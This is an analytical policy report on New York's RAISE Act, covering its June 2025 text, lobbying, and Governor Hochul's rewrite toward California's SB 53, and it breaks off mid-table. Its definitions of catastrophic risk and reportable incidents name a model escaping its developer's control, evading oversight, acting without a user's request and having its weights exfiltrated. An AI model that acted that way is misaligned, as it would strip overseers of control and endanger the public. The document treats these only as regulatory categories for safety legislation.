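# New York's RAISE Act and whether child-safety politics displaced catastrophic-risk legislation on AI

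## Did child safety replace catastrophic risk in AI politics, and why look to New York?

New York's RAISE Act, short for the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, is a state law that requires companies developing the most capable artificial intelligence models to publish how they guard against disasters and to report serious incidents to the state. The Legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite much of it, which they did by March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

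Over the same period, American lawmakers working on AI increasingly turned to the harm that chatbots may do to children. This raised the possibility that child-safety politics had displaced legislation on AI disasters instead of growing beside it.

### Frontier models, catastrophic risk and companion chatbots

A frontier model is one of the largest general-purpose AI models. Legislators need a measurable threshold and have mostly chosen computing power. The amended RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed as bill S8828, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later rounds of training. The model must also be general-purpose, with broad training data and many possible uses, so the law would not cover a system that could only read X-rays, however large it was.

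The same text defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm counts only if it happens in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. It could also escape the control of its developer or user.

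A companion chatbot is designed to simulate a personal relationship with its user, but legal definitions vary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and exempts customer-service bots. New York's 2025 law instead defines them by what they do, such as keeping information about the user between sessions, according to *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), a survey of state bills by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. The survey adds that a definition based on conversational ability may also cover general-purpose assistants.

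So one product can fall under both kinds of law, but the harms they cover hardly overlap. A companion chatbot law does not address bioweapons. A frontier safety law of this type does not directly address a teenager's suicide after months of talking with a chatbot, because that is one death, far below the threshold of 50, and it follows none of the listed routes.

### SB 1047 and its veto

In May 2023 hundreds of technology executives and researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In February 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that addressed this concern. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, take reasonable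 care to prevent mass-casualty harms, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down models under their direct control. The Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) singled out the shutdown requirement.

The bill passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9 in its final form. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against it, as did eight of California's own members of Congress. In a letter quoted in The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, the members complained that the bill leaned towards "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable harms such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener called this "bad-faith whataboutism". It was an early version of the dispute between present and future harms,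 though chatbots that befriend children were not yet among the present harms being cited.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that a rule for only the largest models could create a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored where a system was used and what data it handled. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should act before a catastrophe rather than after one. An expert working group then published a report in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 later that year. A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and describes transparency as its main instrument. New York's legislators later used SB 53 as their template.

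### Chatbots and children

In October 2024, the month after the veto, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) calls the eventual settlement a landmark for cases of AI-related harm. The defendants, who included Google, settled four more suits in New York, Colorado and Texas at about the same time, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* reports their claim that ChatGPT guided him to the decision. OpenAI says he misused the product.

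Official attention came quickly in August and September 2025. Nguyen, Meyer and Levine, in *AI Companions & Harms to Children*, trace much of it to a Reuters report on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with minors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation, and 44 state attorneys general warned the technology companies that they would be held accountable for their decisions on child safety. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's parent, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children (Ortutay 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*). The commissioners approved the inquiry 3–0, under an administration that otherwise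 opposed new rules on AI. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, described lawmakers of both parties as visibly frustrated at a Senate hearing on the same harms.

Five states, including New York and California, enacted chatbot laws in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October, requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. That month he also vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064, saying it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. He had done much the same on catastrophic risk, vetoing the broad SB 1047 and signing the narrower SB 53.

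By early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, with sponsors split almost evenly between the parties. In April bereaved families wrote to the leaders of two Senate committees before a session on chatbot legislation, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). In October eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, and on 28 October Hochul signed a law that bars a dozen "unsafe" companion features for users under 18, including the bot claiming to have emotions. According to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January, the same day as the RAISE Act.

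None of this pushed catastrophic risk out of public view. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were divided over whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Some parents connected catastrophic risk with their children's safety. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report, describes parents who wondered whether AI would end humanity before their children grew up.

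### Chapter amendments and preemption

A New York governor can veto a bill, sign it, or sign it on the understanding that the Legislature will soon pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, to change the first. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by the open-government advocacy group Reinvent Albany, gives a hypothetical example. Legislators pass a bill cutting the limit on donations to candidates for governor from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the cut but wants to avoid the bad press of a veto, and so signs the bill in return for a second one that sets the limit at $12,000. The limit is $2,000 until the second bill becomes law.

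The agreement is informal and binds nobody, although Reinvent Albany knows of no case in which one fell through at the last step. The governor, the leaders of the two chambers and the bill's sponsors negotiate it in private. The changes they agree on can be as small as a corrected cross-reference or large enough to gut the bill, and Reinvent Albany notes that journalists are less likely to cover complicated changes than a veto. In the RAISE Act, California's text replaced much of the Legislature's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

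Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and Wiener told The New Republic that it normally does so when it sets up a comprehensive scheme of its own. In Wiener's view, a president cannot nullify a state law by executive order. Republican leaders in Congress tried more than once in 2025 to block state AI laws without replacing them, and President Trump then turned to an executive order against those laws.

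### Four hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is **replacement**, in which child safety takes the place of catastrophic risk and frontier safety bills stall for lack of attention. In *AI & Child Safety*, an essay from soon after the Raine suit, Leicht argues that AI policy moves when a shocking event connects it to something voters care about. Lawmakers can then use that momentum for a narrow remedy such as age limits, and developers have reason to encourage them because a narrow remedy relieves the pressure for anything wider. A year later, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, that technology companies were helping to draft state chatbot rules while seeking exemptions for key products. That fits Leicht's suspicion about the companies, but it does not show that any frontier bill lost support as a result. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation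 Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* is closer to evidence of replacement, because it reports that state lawmakers were moving from sweeping AI bills to narrow ones centred on chatbots. However, sweeping AI bills are a larger class than frontier safety bills, so their number can fall while the number of frontier safety bills rises.

The **side by side** hypothesis is that as attention to AI grows, legislators pass more laws on both child safety and catastrophic risk. Legislators have no fixed quota of AI bills, and different committees and advocates can work on each subject.

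**Dilution** means that frontier safety laws still pass, but with weaker provisions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports a change of this kind, a cut in the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Child safety could contribute by drawing reporters' and advocates' attention away while negotiators weaken a technical bill. Leicht's argument allows for dilution as well as replacement, since a weak law may leave little demand for a strong one.

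The last hypothesis, **carrying**, has a friendly and an unfriendly form. In the friendly form, concern for children helps frontier rules pass. Danny Weiss of the advocacy group Common Sense Media says in Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* that concern for children brought safety into a debate otherwise about beating China. Weiss's organisation wanted AB 1064 to require safety audits of AI products, and the same kind of testing could check whether a product helps with weapons. Some opponents of regulation expect the same effect and dislike it. A writer for the Foundation for American Innovation describes people at war with AI in general who treat child safety as a "useful entry point". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is less hopeful. He told Transformer that he preferred federal transparency and auditing rules that would include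 risks to children, and worried about a patchwork of separate laws. In the unfriendly form, politicians trade one subject against the other, for instance in a federal bill that spares state child-safety laws but overrides state frontier safety laws.

| Hypothesis | Bills passed | Content | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Frontier safety bills stall or fail while child-safety laws multiply, and the decline starts after the chatbot cases | New AI laws contain nothing on catastrophic risk | Earlier supporters of frontier bills vote no, or leaders never call a vote |
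| Side by side | Both kinds pass in growing numbers, often in the same states | Frontier laws keep most of what their sponsors proposed | The same legislators back both, and margins on frontier bills hold |
| Dilution | Frontier laws keep passing | Penalties, duties or coverage shrink from one version to the next | Wide margins, wider for the weaker text |
| Carrying (help) | Frontier rules pass in the same package as child-safety rules, or just behind them | Both draw on shared tools such as audits | Legislators who resist frontier rules alone accept the package |
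| Carrying (trade) | Child-safety rules advance in the deal that stops frontier rules | Exemptions protect one kind of state law and not the other | Support depends on the child-safety part |

These predictions can mislead if one ignores timing and cause. A drop in frontier bills after 2025 might have nothing to do with children, because governments were already turning from AI's risks to its economic promise. Lawfare traces that change through the 2025 Paris summit and that year's G7 leaders' statement. Similarly, a weaker law does not by itself show that child safety diluted it. California's move from SB 1047 to the weaker SB 53 began with a veto that came before the Garcia suit.

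### Why New York

The RAISE Act was pending while the shift happened. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, dates its introduction to 27 March 2025, its passage to 12 June and its signature to 19 December. The Legislature voted before the Meta document, the FTC inquiry and the Raine suit, so its vote is a poor test of whether child safety replaced catastrophic risk. The following six months are a better test, because Hochul could have let the bill die and signed something about children instead, as is the winter in which legislators passed the chapter amendment. New York also acted on child safety, enacting a companion chatbot law in 2025.

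The bill also had strong opponents. Hochul would not accept it as passed. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), wants a single federal law to override state laws. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. The PAC later campaigned against the bill's sponsor in the Assembly. The White House was also preparing to withhold money from states with laws like SB 53. If attention to frontier risk had faded, the bill should have been easy to drop.

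New York alone can settle only part of the question. It borrowed heavily from a law California had already enacted, so the two are not independent cases, and private negotiations leave few records of why anyone gave way. The explanations labeled "side by side", "dilution" and the friendly form of "carrying" would also all predict that the bill would be signed. Telling them apart depends on comparing the text the Legislature passed in June 2025 with what was left of it in March 2026.

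## What bill did New York's Legislature pass in June 2025?

Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat, introduced the RAISE Act in the State Assembly on 5 March 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, introduced the matching Senate bill on 27 March. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* dates the first amended version, print A, to 3 June and the second, print B, to 9 June. The bill spent eleven weeks in the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, then cleared the Senate's Rules Committee, the Senate and the Assembly all on 12 June, just before the Senate adjourned.

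### What changed between March and June

Gounardes's original bill was stronger than the one that passed. The March version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the audit report. It would have barred them from punishing employees or contractors who warned of a risk of mass harm. It would also have required a company to publish a safety protocol before it began training its first qualifying model.

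| | Original, 27 March | Print A, 3 June | Print B, 9 June (passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 5% of total computing cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 15% of total computing cost | $30 million | $30 million |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protocol due before first training | Yes | Yes | No |
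| Incident reports go to | Attorney general | Homeland security division | Both |
| Computing that counts towards cost | Training | Training | Final training run only |
| Ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Print A mostly changed the penalties and who received the reports. In that print, the New York State Senate also limited the law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Print B, six days later, made the deep cuts, dropping the audits, the whistleblower section and a clause that would have let courts hold affiliated companies liable when a developer had arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability.

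The reasons for the cuts are only partly on record. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that the audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness, and notes that a California expert group recommended third-party audits that same week. Bores said the whistleblower section was cut because New York's labor law already covered most or all of the conduct in it. He also discussed how amendments had curtailed the bill in general in a radio interview, Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025). After the vote, the Monday Morning Memo (2025), a newsletter on state politics, reported that the bill protected whistleblowers, although that section had been removed.

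The switch to flat penalties helped the biggest companies. The old and new maximums are equal at $200 million of total computing cost, where 5% is $10 million and 15% is $30 million. For a developer that had spent $2 billion, the maximum first penalty fell from $100 million under the March text to $10 million under the June one. For a developer just over the $100 million line, it doubled from $5 million to $10 million.

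Child safety is unlikely to explain why the bill lost two of its four main duties. The cuts came before officials turned their attention to chatbots that summer, and MultiState attributes them to concerns about cost, effectiveness and overlap with existing law.

### What the June 2025 bill required

The bill covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. Developers estimated that cost themselves, using average published US cloud computing prices at the start of training. The bill imposed duties only on "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one such model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. MultiState expected it to apply to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and almost no one else. Universities doing academic research were exempt.

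The bill also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using this technique on ChatGPT, as MultiState notes. A distilled copy of a frontier model counted as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. But the $100 million total still applied to the company, so a firm whose only frontier model was a $6 million copy would have had no duties under the bill.

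The bill defined a **critical harm** as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property, caused or "materially enabled" by a large developer's frontier model. The harm had to come through one of the same four kinds of weapon as in the amended law, or through a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that, if a person did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

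The June text made a developer's responsibility harder to establish when a human attacker was involved, as in most of the weapons scenarios. Suppose a group uses a chatbot to help it make a nerve agent and kills 150 people. Under the March text, the developer was responsible if it had made the attack substantially easier or more likely. Under the June text, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the attack, and the attackers' conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities. The harm also had to be one that a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented.

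**The safety protocol.** Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol and put it into practice. The protocol had to describe:

- protections that would reduce the risk of critical harm
- cybersecurity good enough to lower the risk of theft or misuse, including by sophisticated attackers
- the tests for unreasonable risk, including whether someone could misuse or modify the model and whether it could evade its developer's control

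The developer also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance and review the protocol every year. It could remove trade secrets and other sensitive material from the published protocol, but on request it had to give the state a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Test records had to be detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and the developer had to keep them for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards.

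The bill required developers to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general and its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services within 72 hours of learning of it, or of knowing enough to reasonably believe it had happened. Reportable incidents included critical harm itself, theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it behaves), unauthorised use, critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting without a user's request. Apart from critical harm itself, an incident counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of critical harm, so an AI agent that deleted the wrong files would not normally have qualified.

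Only the attorney general could sue under the bill. Penalties depended on the severity of the violation, up to the $10 million and $30 million limits, and the attorney general could also seek an injunction. The bill gave private citizens no new right to sue but left their existing rights under other laws unchanged.

### How a deployment ban differs from a duty to disclose

Most of these clauses dealt with documentation, publication and incident reporting. Two clauses in the New York State Senate text went further, requiring "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm and prohibiting a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

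Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent. The developer publishes the result and releases the model anyway, with no filter. Under a law that only requires disclosure, this is legal, though customers, reporters or legislators may react to the published result. Under the June 2025 bill, the release itself would have been a violation even if the developer had disclosed the risk honestly, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop it before anyone was hurt.

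The ban did not require developers to get state approval before releasing a model. The developer made the first judgement about risk, and the attorney general could challenge it. A court could have found a risk unreasonable even if the developer had sincerely thought it acceptable. MultiState's summary describes the ban as covering models that the developer itself determines to be too risky, but the bill's text has no such condition.

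The bill did not define "unreasonable". Courts would probably have treated it much as they treat negligence, by weighing how likely and how large the harm was against the burden of preventing it. This would have been difficult when the harm had never happened and the developer held most of the evidence. The disclosure duties would have helped, because the test records developers had to keep could have become evidence in a case under the ban.

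The ban also covered some models that the public would never see, because the bill's definition of "deploy" included using a model internally, for example to run the developer's own business. Internal use for training, development, evaluation or legal compliance was exempt.

For companies of this size, the injunction was a bigger threat than the fine. A first penalty could not exceed a tenth of the minimum computing spend that brought a company under the bill, while a blocked release could cost the company far more. The ban was among the clauses later dropped in negotiations with Hochul.

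### A 58–1 vote with no debate

The Senate passed the bill 58–1. The bill appears between two property tax bills in the Senate's stenographic record, *Regular Session* (2025). Jeremy Cooney, whom Open States lists as a Democrat, cast the only no vote and gave no explanation. Two Republicans, George Borrello and Tony Palumbo, were among the bill's co-sponsors.

The Assembly passed the Senate's version of the bill the same day. Plural Policy's *A 6453* lists 48 sponsors for the Assembly version, nearly a third of the chamber. Plural Policy's *S 6953* records that the Assembly passed the Senate bill but doesn't break down the vote, so the evidence of bipartisan support is stronger for the Senate than for the Assembly.

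The 58–1 vote is limited evidence of support for the bill, because no senator asked a question about it. Later in the same session, Gounardes brought up the Stop Deep Fakes Act, which would have required AI tools to attach information about origin to the images, audio and video they produce. Senator Mark Walczyk, a Republican, asked about ten questions on that bill, including whether it would hurt New York's chances of becoming an AI hub, whether it covered Snapchat filters and livestreams, and what it would mean for small businesses. Senators could have raised most of these concerns about the RAISE Act too. A yes vote also carried little risk, since MultiState estimates that Hochul used chapter amendments to renegotiate about one in seven of the bills that reached her.

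Even so, the vote is hard to reconcile with the idea that lawmakers found catastrophic risk too remote or too embarrassing to support. The bill also wasn't competing with child-safety bills for calendar time that week. MultiState lists four other AI bills that passed before adjournment, none of them about children. They covered rent-setting algorithms, state agencies' use of AI, synthetic performers in advertisements and rights over digital replicas.

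### How the sponsors argued for it

Gounardes gave the only speech on the bill, to explain his vote. He said he was "not talking about your chatbots" but about the most expensive systems, built with the most computing power. He wanted to prevent their use in making chemical and biological weapons, which he said the technology was already "fully capable of". He also said that Anthropic's chief executive had written in the New York Times the week before that the government should require companies like his to have safety plans.

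The claim about weapons went further than the evidence in Gounardes's own press release. According to *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025), OpenAI had found that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. That finding is serious, but it falls well short of showing that a model can make a weapon.

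The press release, unlike the speech, begins with children. Gounardes asks, "Would you let your child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags?" and then asks why a parent would let the child use powerful AI without safeguards. The rest of the release is about hacking, biological attacks, automated crime and loss of control over AI. It does not mention children again, and the bill's text does not mention them either. The comparison suggests that Gounardes saw parents' worries as a good way to introduce the subject to the public, which fits the friendly form of the carrying hypothesis. But it is weak evidence that concern for children won any votes, because he did not use the argument on the Senate floor.

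Bores presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their word. "Developers promised to keep us safe; this bipartisan bill ensures they keep that promise," he posted on the night it passed. In MLex's *New York lawmakers announce passage of frontier AI safety bill* (2025), he says that Americans had been "screaming for" basic guardrails. His argument is close to consumer protection, treating the public as customers to whom the companies had made a promise. The sponsors continued to focus on severe risks for the rest of the year. Their December announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), again gave bioweapons and automated crime as examples, although by then months of news about chatbots and teenagers had given them an obvious alternative.

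### Should a state have passed it?

Published objections concerned the bill's drafting and whether any state should regulate frontier models. Kevin Frazier opposed the bill in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, and supported a federal ban on state AI laws that Congress was then considering. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, replied on the same site five days after the vote. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) lists four objections from Frazier's article: the penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, the attorney general would have too few resources and would use them badly, words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were vague, and there might not be enough independent auditors.

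Some of these criticisms fit the final text better than others. The point about auditors no longer applied, because legislators had removed the audits on 9 June. The point about penalties was fair, and the amendments had caused the problem by removing the March print's percentage scale, under which penalties would have grown with the company. The problem matters less than it sounds, because no small company had spent $100 million on computing. The criticism of vagueness was also fair, and it mattered most for the deployment ban, because a developer had to guess what a court would call unreasonable.

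The objection about resources is the strongest of the four. The bill gave the attorney general sole power to enforce a highly technical law but no money or staff to do it. Salib answers that every regulator has limited resources and every law has some vague terms, so objections like these would defeat any law. That is true, but judging whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release takes expertise that few state offices have, so this law could be unusually hard to enforce even if it is no vaguer than average.

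Salib is more convincing on timing. One state law cannot create a patchwork of conflicting rules, and in June 2025 no state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk. Other states could copy New York's text more easily than write their own, and Congress could still override state laws later if they began to conflict. Salib also thought opponents could reasonably hold out for a federal law only if they could describe a better one and had reason to expect Congress to pass it. The Trump administration was openly hostile to AI safety rules, and the proposed ten-year ban on state laws would have put nothing in their place.

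Events have mostly supported him. No federal replacement came in 2025, and states did copy each other, although New York borrowed from California rather than the reverse. But Frazier's side had a point about uniformity. If the June text had taken effect unchanged, a model release could have been illegal in New York while California mainly required disclosure.

Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein had argued in 2024 that one state's view of the right trade-off between AI's risks and benefits may not match the country's. The June bill was open to this objection because it applied to any frontier model operating even partly in New York, which MultiState expected to make it a de facto national standard. Salib defends the bill as "light-touch" because companies chose their own safeguards. His summary of its main provisions covers the protocol and the safeguards but omits the deployment ban, which was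 the hardest clause to describe as light-touch.

The Senate did not deliver the bill to Governor Hochul until 9 December, almost six months after the vote. The chapter amendment that followed, as printed by the New York State Senate, repealed the June text and replaced it with a new article.

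## What did the governor change before she signed the bill?

Hochul took six months to act on the RAISE Act and then replaced almost all of it. During those months, technology investors and trade groups asked her to veto the bill or bring its text closer to California's SB 53. In December she proposed a near-copy of SB 53. The sponsors refused it, won some provisions back, and accepted a chapter amendment in exchange for her signature.

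### Six months of lobbying

Bores had asked the industry for objections before he introduced the bill. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that he sent the main AI companies one draft in 2024 and a second that December. Some replied in detail. He said certain Californian venture capital groups declined to comment on the drafts and later spent money to kill the bill.

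The best-documented spending came from the American Innovators Network, an alliance for small technology start-ups. Its partners include the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. According to Transformer, the network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Google showed the network's ads on the RAISE Act more than 6 million times. In August, Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) described the campaign as an attempt to get a veto, and the group's web page *Protect New York’s Tech Economy* asked readers to demand one. The group warned there of "crushing costs on startups", although the June bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing.

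The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities, made a better argument when it wrote to legislative leaders that the bill would block the release of frontier open-source models, because developers would be liable for uses they could not control. The deployment ban would have most affected companies that publish their model weights, since they cannot withdraw a model once others have copied it. The Alliance also spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertising in the month before the governor signed the bill, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025).

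The sponsors later said that their opponents had spent "millions". These two groups disclosed about $370,000, part of which went on other bills. That total excludes the largest AI companies, whose spending on this bill is harder to isolate. Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). A companion article, *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025), says that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, concentrated their spending in the state on bills like the RAISE Act. A company can lobby on a bill without opposing it, so these filings alone do not show what any of the three wanted.

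Both sides also raised money for Hochul's re-election. Bores co-hosted a dinner in October that brought in nearly $250,000, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2026). Dayen, the editor of The American Prospect, reports that the investor Ron Conway and Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade association, held fundraisers too. Conway had opposed the bill for months and backed the super PAC Leading the Future. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had let the bill linger to collect donations from both sides. Her spokeswoman, Kristin Devoe, denied that donations affected her decisions. The delay also has a more ordinary explanation. Newsom did not sign SB 53 until 29 September, and after that Hochul had an existing text to work from.

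### A near-copy of California's law

On 9 December, the day the bill reached her, Hochul sent it back with the entire text crossed out and replaced. Lapowsky first reported the change in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, citing two people who had read the new text. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) described it as nearly verbatim SB 53. The governor had ten days to act, not counting Sundays, so the sponsors had until 20 December to change her mind.

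AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California law, shows what she proposed to import. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics, including danger thresholds, outside testing, cybersecurity and the internal use of its models. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send that office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not set a level of safety that a model must meet before release.

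Late amendments had already weakened SB 53 considerably before it reached Newsom. The San Francisco Public Press reports that they cut its fines, narrowed its whistleblower protections, relaxed its reporting requirements and removed its outside audits after the industry complained.

Lapowsky's sources called the governor's offer "take it or leave it". The proposal would have added no duties for large developers beyond those they already had in California, so one source saw little difference between signing it and vetoing the bill. Signing it would still have given New York's attorney general the power to punish violations, which has some value if California's is slow to act.

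Axios' source also said that the proposal dropped the requirement to report security incidents. According to Dayen's more precise account, the proposal kept the requirement but extended the deadline from 72 hours to 15 days. A comparison of the texts shows that the proposal also covered far fewer incidents.

Hochul's reasons are partly on record. Technology lobbyists argued for uniform state laws so that companies would know what to expect, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, and she later praised the result as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. Leading the Future had also begun running ads against Bores that week, and one of Lapowsky's sources, speaking anonymously, thought the super PAC had "scared her". Lapowsky's sources also said her text went further than Tech:NYC had asked, since the association had preferred some of the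 RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, so she does not seem to have simply adopted the local lobby's requests.

### The deal of 19 December

The talks stalled at first. Hochul treated her text as a best offer, and the legislators would not accept a bill that weak, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). On 11 December, President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. Eight days later, Hochul and the sponsors had agreed to use SB 53 as the base and add a few provisions.

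The sponsors won back the 72-hour reporting deadline and the rule that a developer must report an incident when it reasonably believes one has happened. They also gained a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the law, and raised the maximum penalty for repeat violations from $1 million to $3 million.

Two wording changes require developers to describe "in detail" in their frameworks how they "handle" each of the ten topics, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" them. In California, a company might write that it considers outside testing case by case, while New York could ask which models it sends to outside testers and at what stage. The wording has some legal force because the amended law penalises a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document".

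Hochul explained the changes in approval memo no. 76, writing that the Legislature's bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Frazier had similarly complained that "unreasonable" and "appropriate" were vague. Yet the replacement language, from SB 53, is more specific only about what a company must write down. It drops the June bill's vague standard for how much risk is too much and does not set another.

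The memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, describes the agreement as "certain clarifications". It lists the frameworks, the 72-hour deadline and the new office, but not the removal of the deployment ban. Under the memo, the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, while the amended law also starts them when the developer reasonably believes that one has. The memo would also have let developers say in a report that they knew little about a model someone else had modified, but the amended law has no such clause.

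Hochul signed the June bill unchanged on 19 December. In early January, Gounardes and Bores introduced a chapter amendment to rewrite it. The Senate passed the amendment on 28 January, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026). The Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

The June bill was to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after signature, and the San Francisco Public Press had reported that legislators needed to finish amending it by then. They finished eight days late. On a plain reading of the two texts, the June bill, including its deployment ban, was therefore in force for about a week. There is no sign that anyone tried to enforce it.

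There is little evidence that child safety figured in the negotiations. When reporters asked about the rewrite, Devoe praised "common-sense laws to protect children, families, and consumers", though the bill does not mention children. She gave several outlets the same statement, so it was probably a stock line about AI policy. It suggests that the governor's office found children easier to talk about than bioweapons. But no account of the talks describes a trade between child safety and catastrophic risk, and the recorded arguments concern cost, uniformity and innovation. Gounardes, who had worked on both issues, told Transformer that he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought his bill to protect children online two years earlier.

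### Three texts compared

The middle column gives SB 53's terms, which the governor's proposal followed almost word for word. The last column gives an assessment of the amended law against the June bill.

| Clause | June 2025 bill | Governor's proposal (SB 53's terms) | Amended law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Weakened: firms with little revenue drop out |
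| Distilled copies of frontier models | Covered above $5 million of computing | No clause | No clause | Removed |
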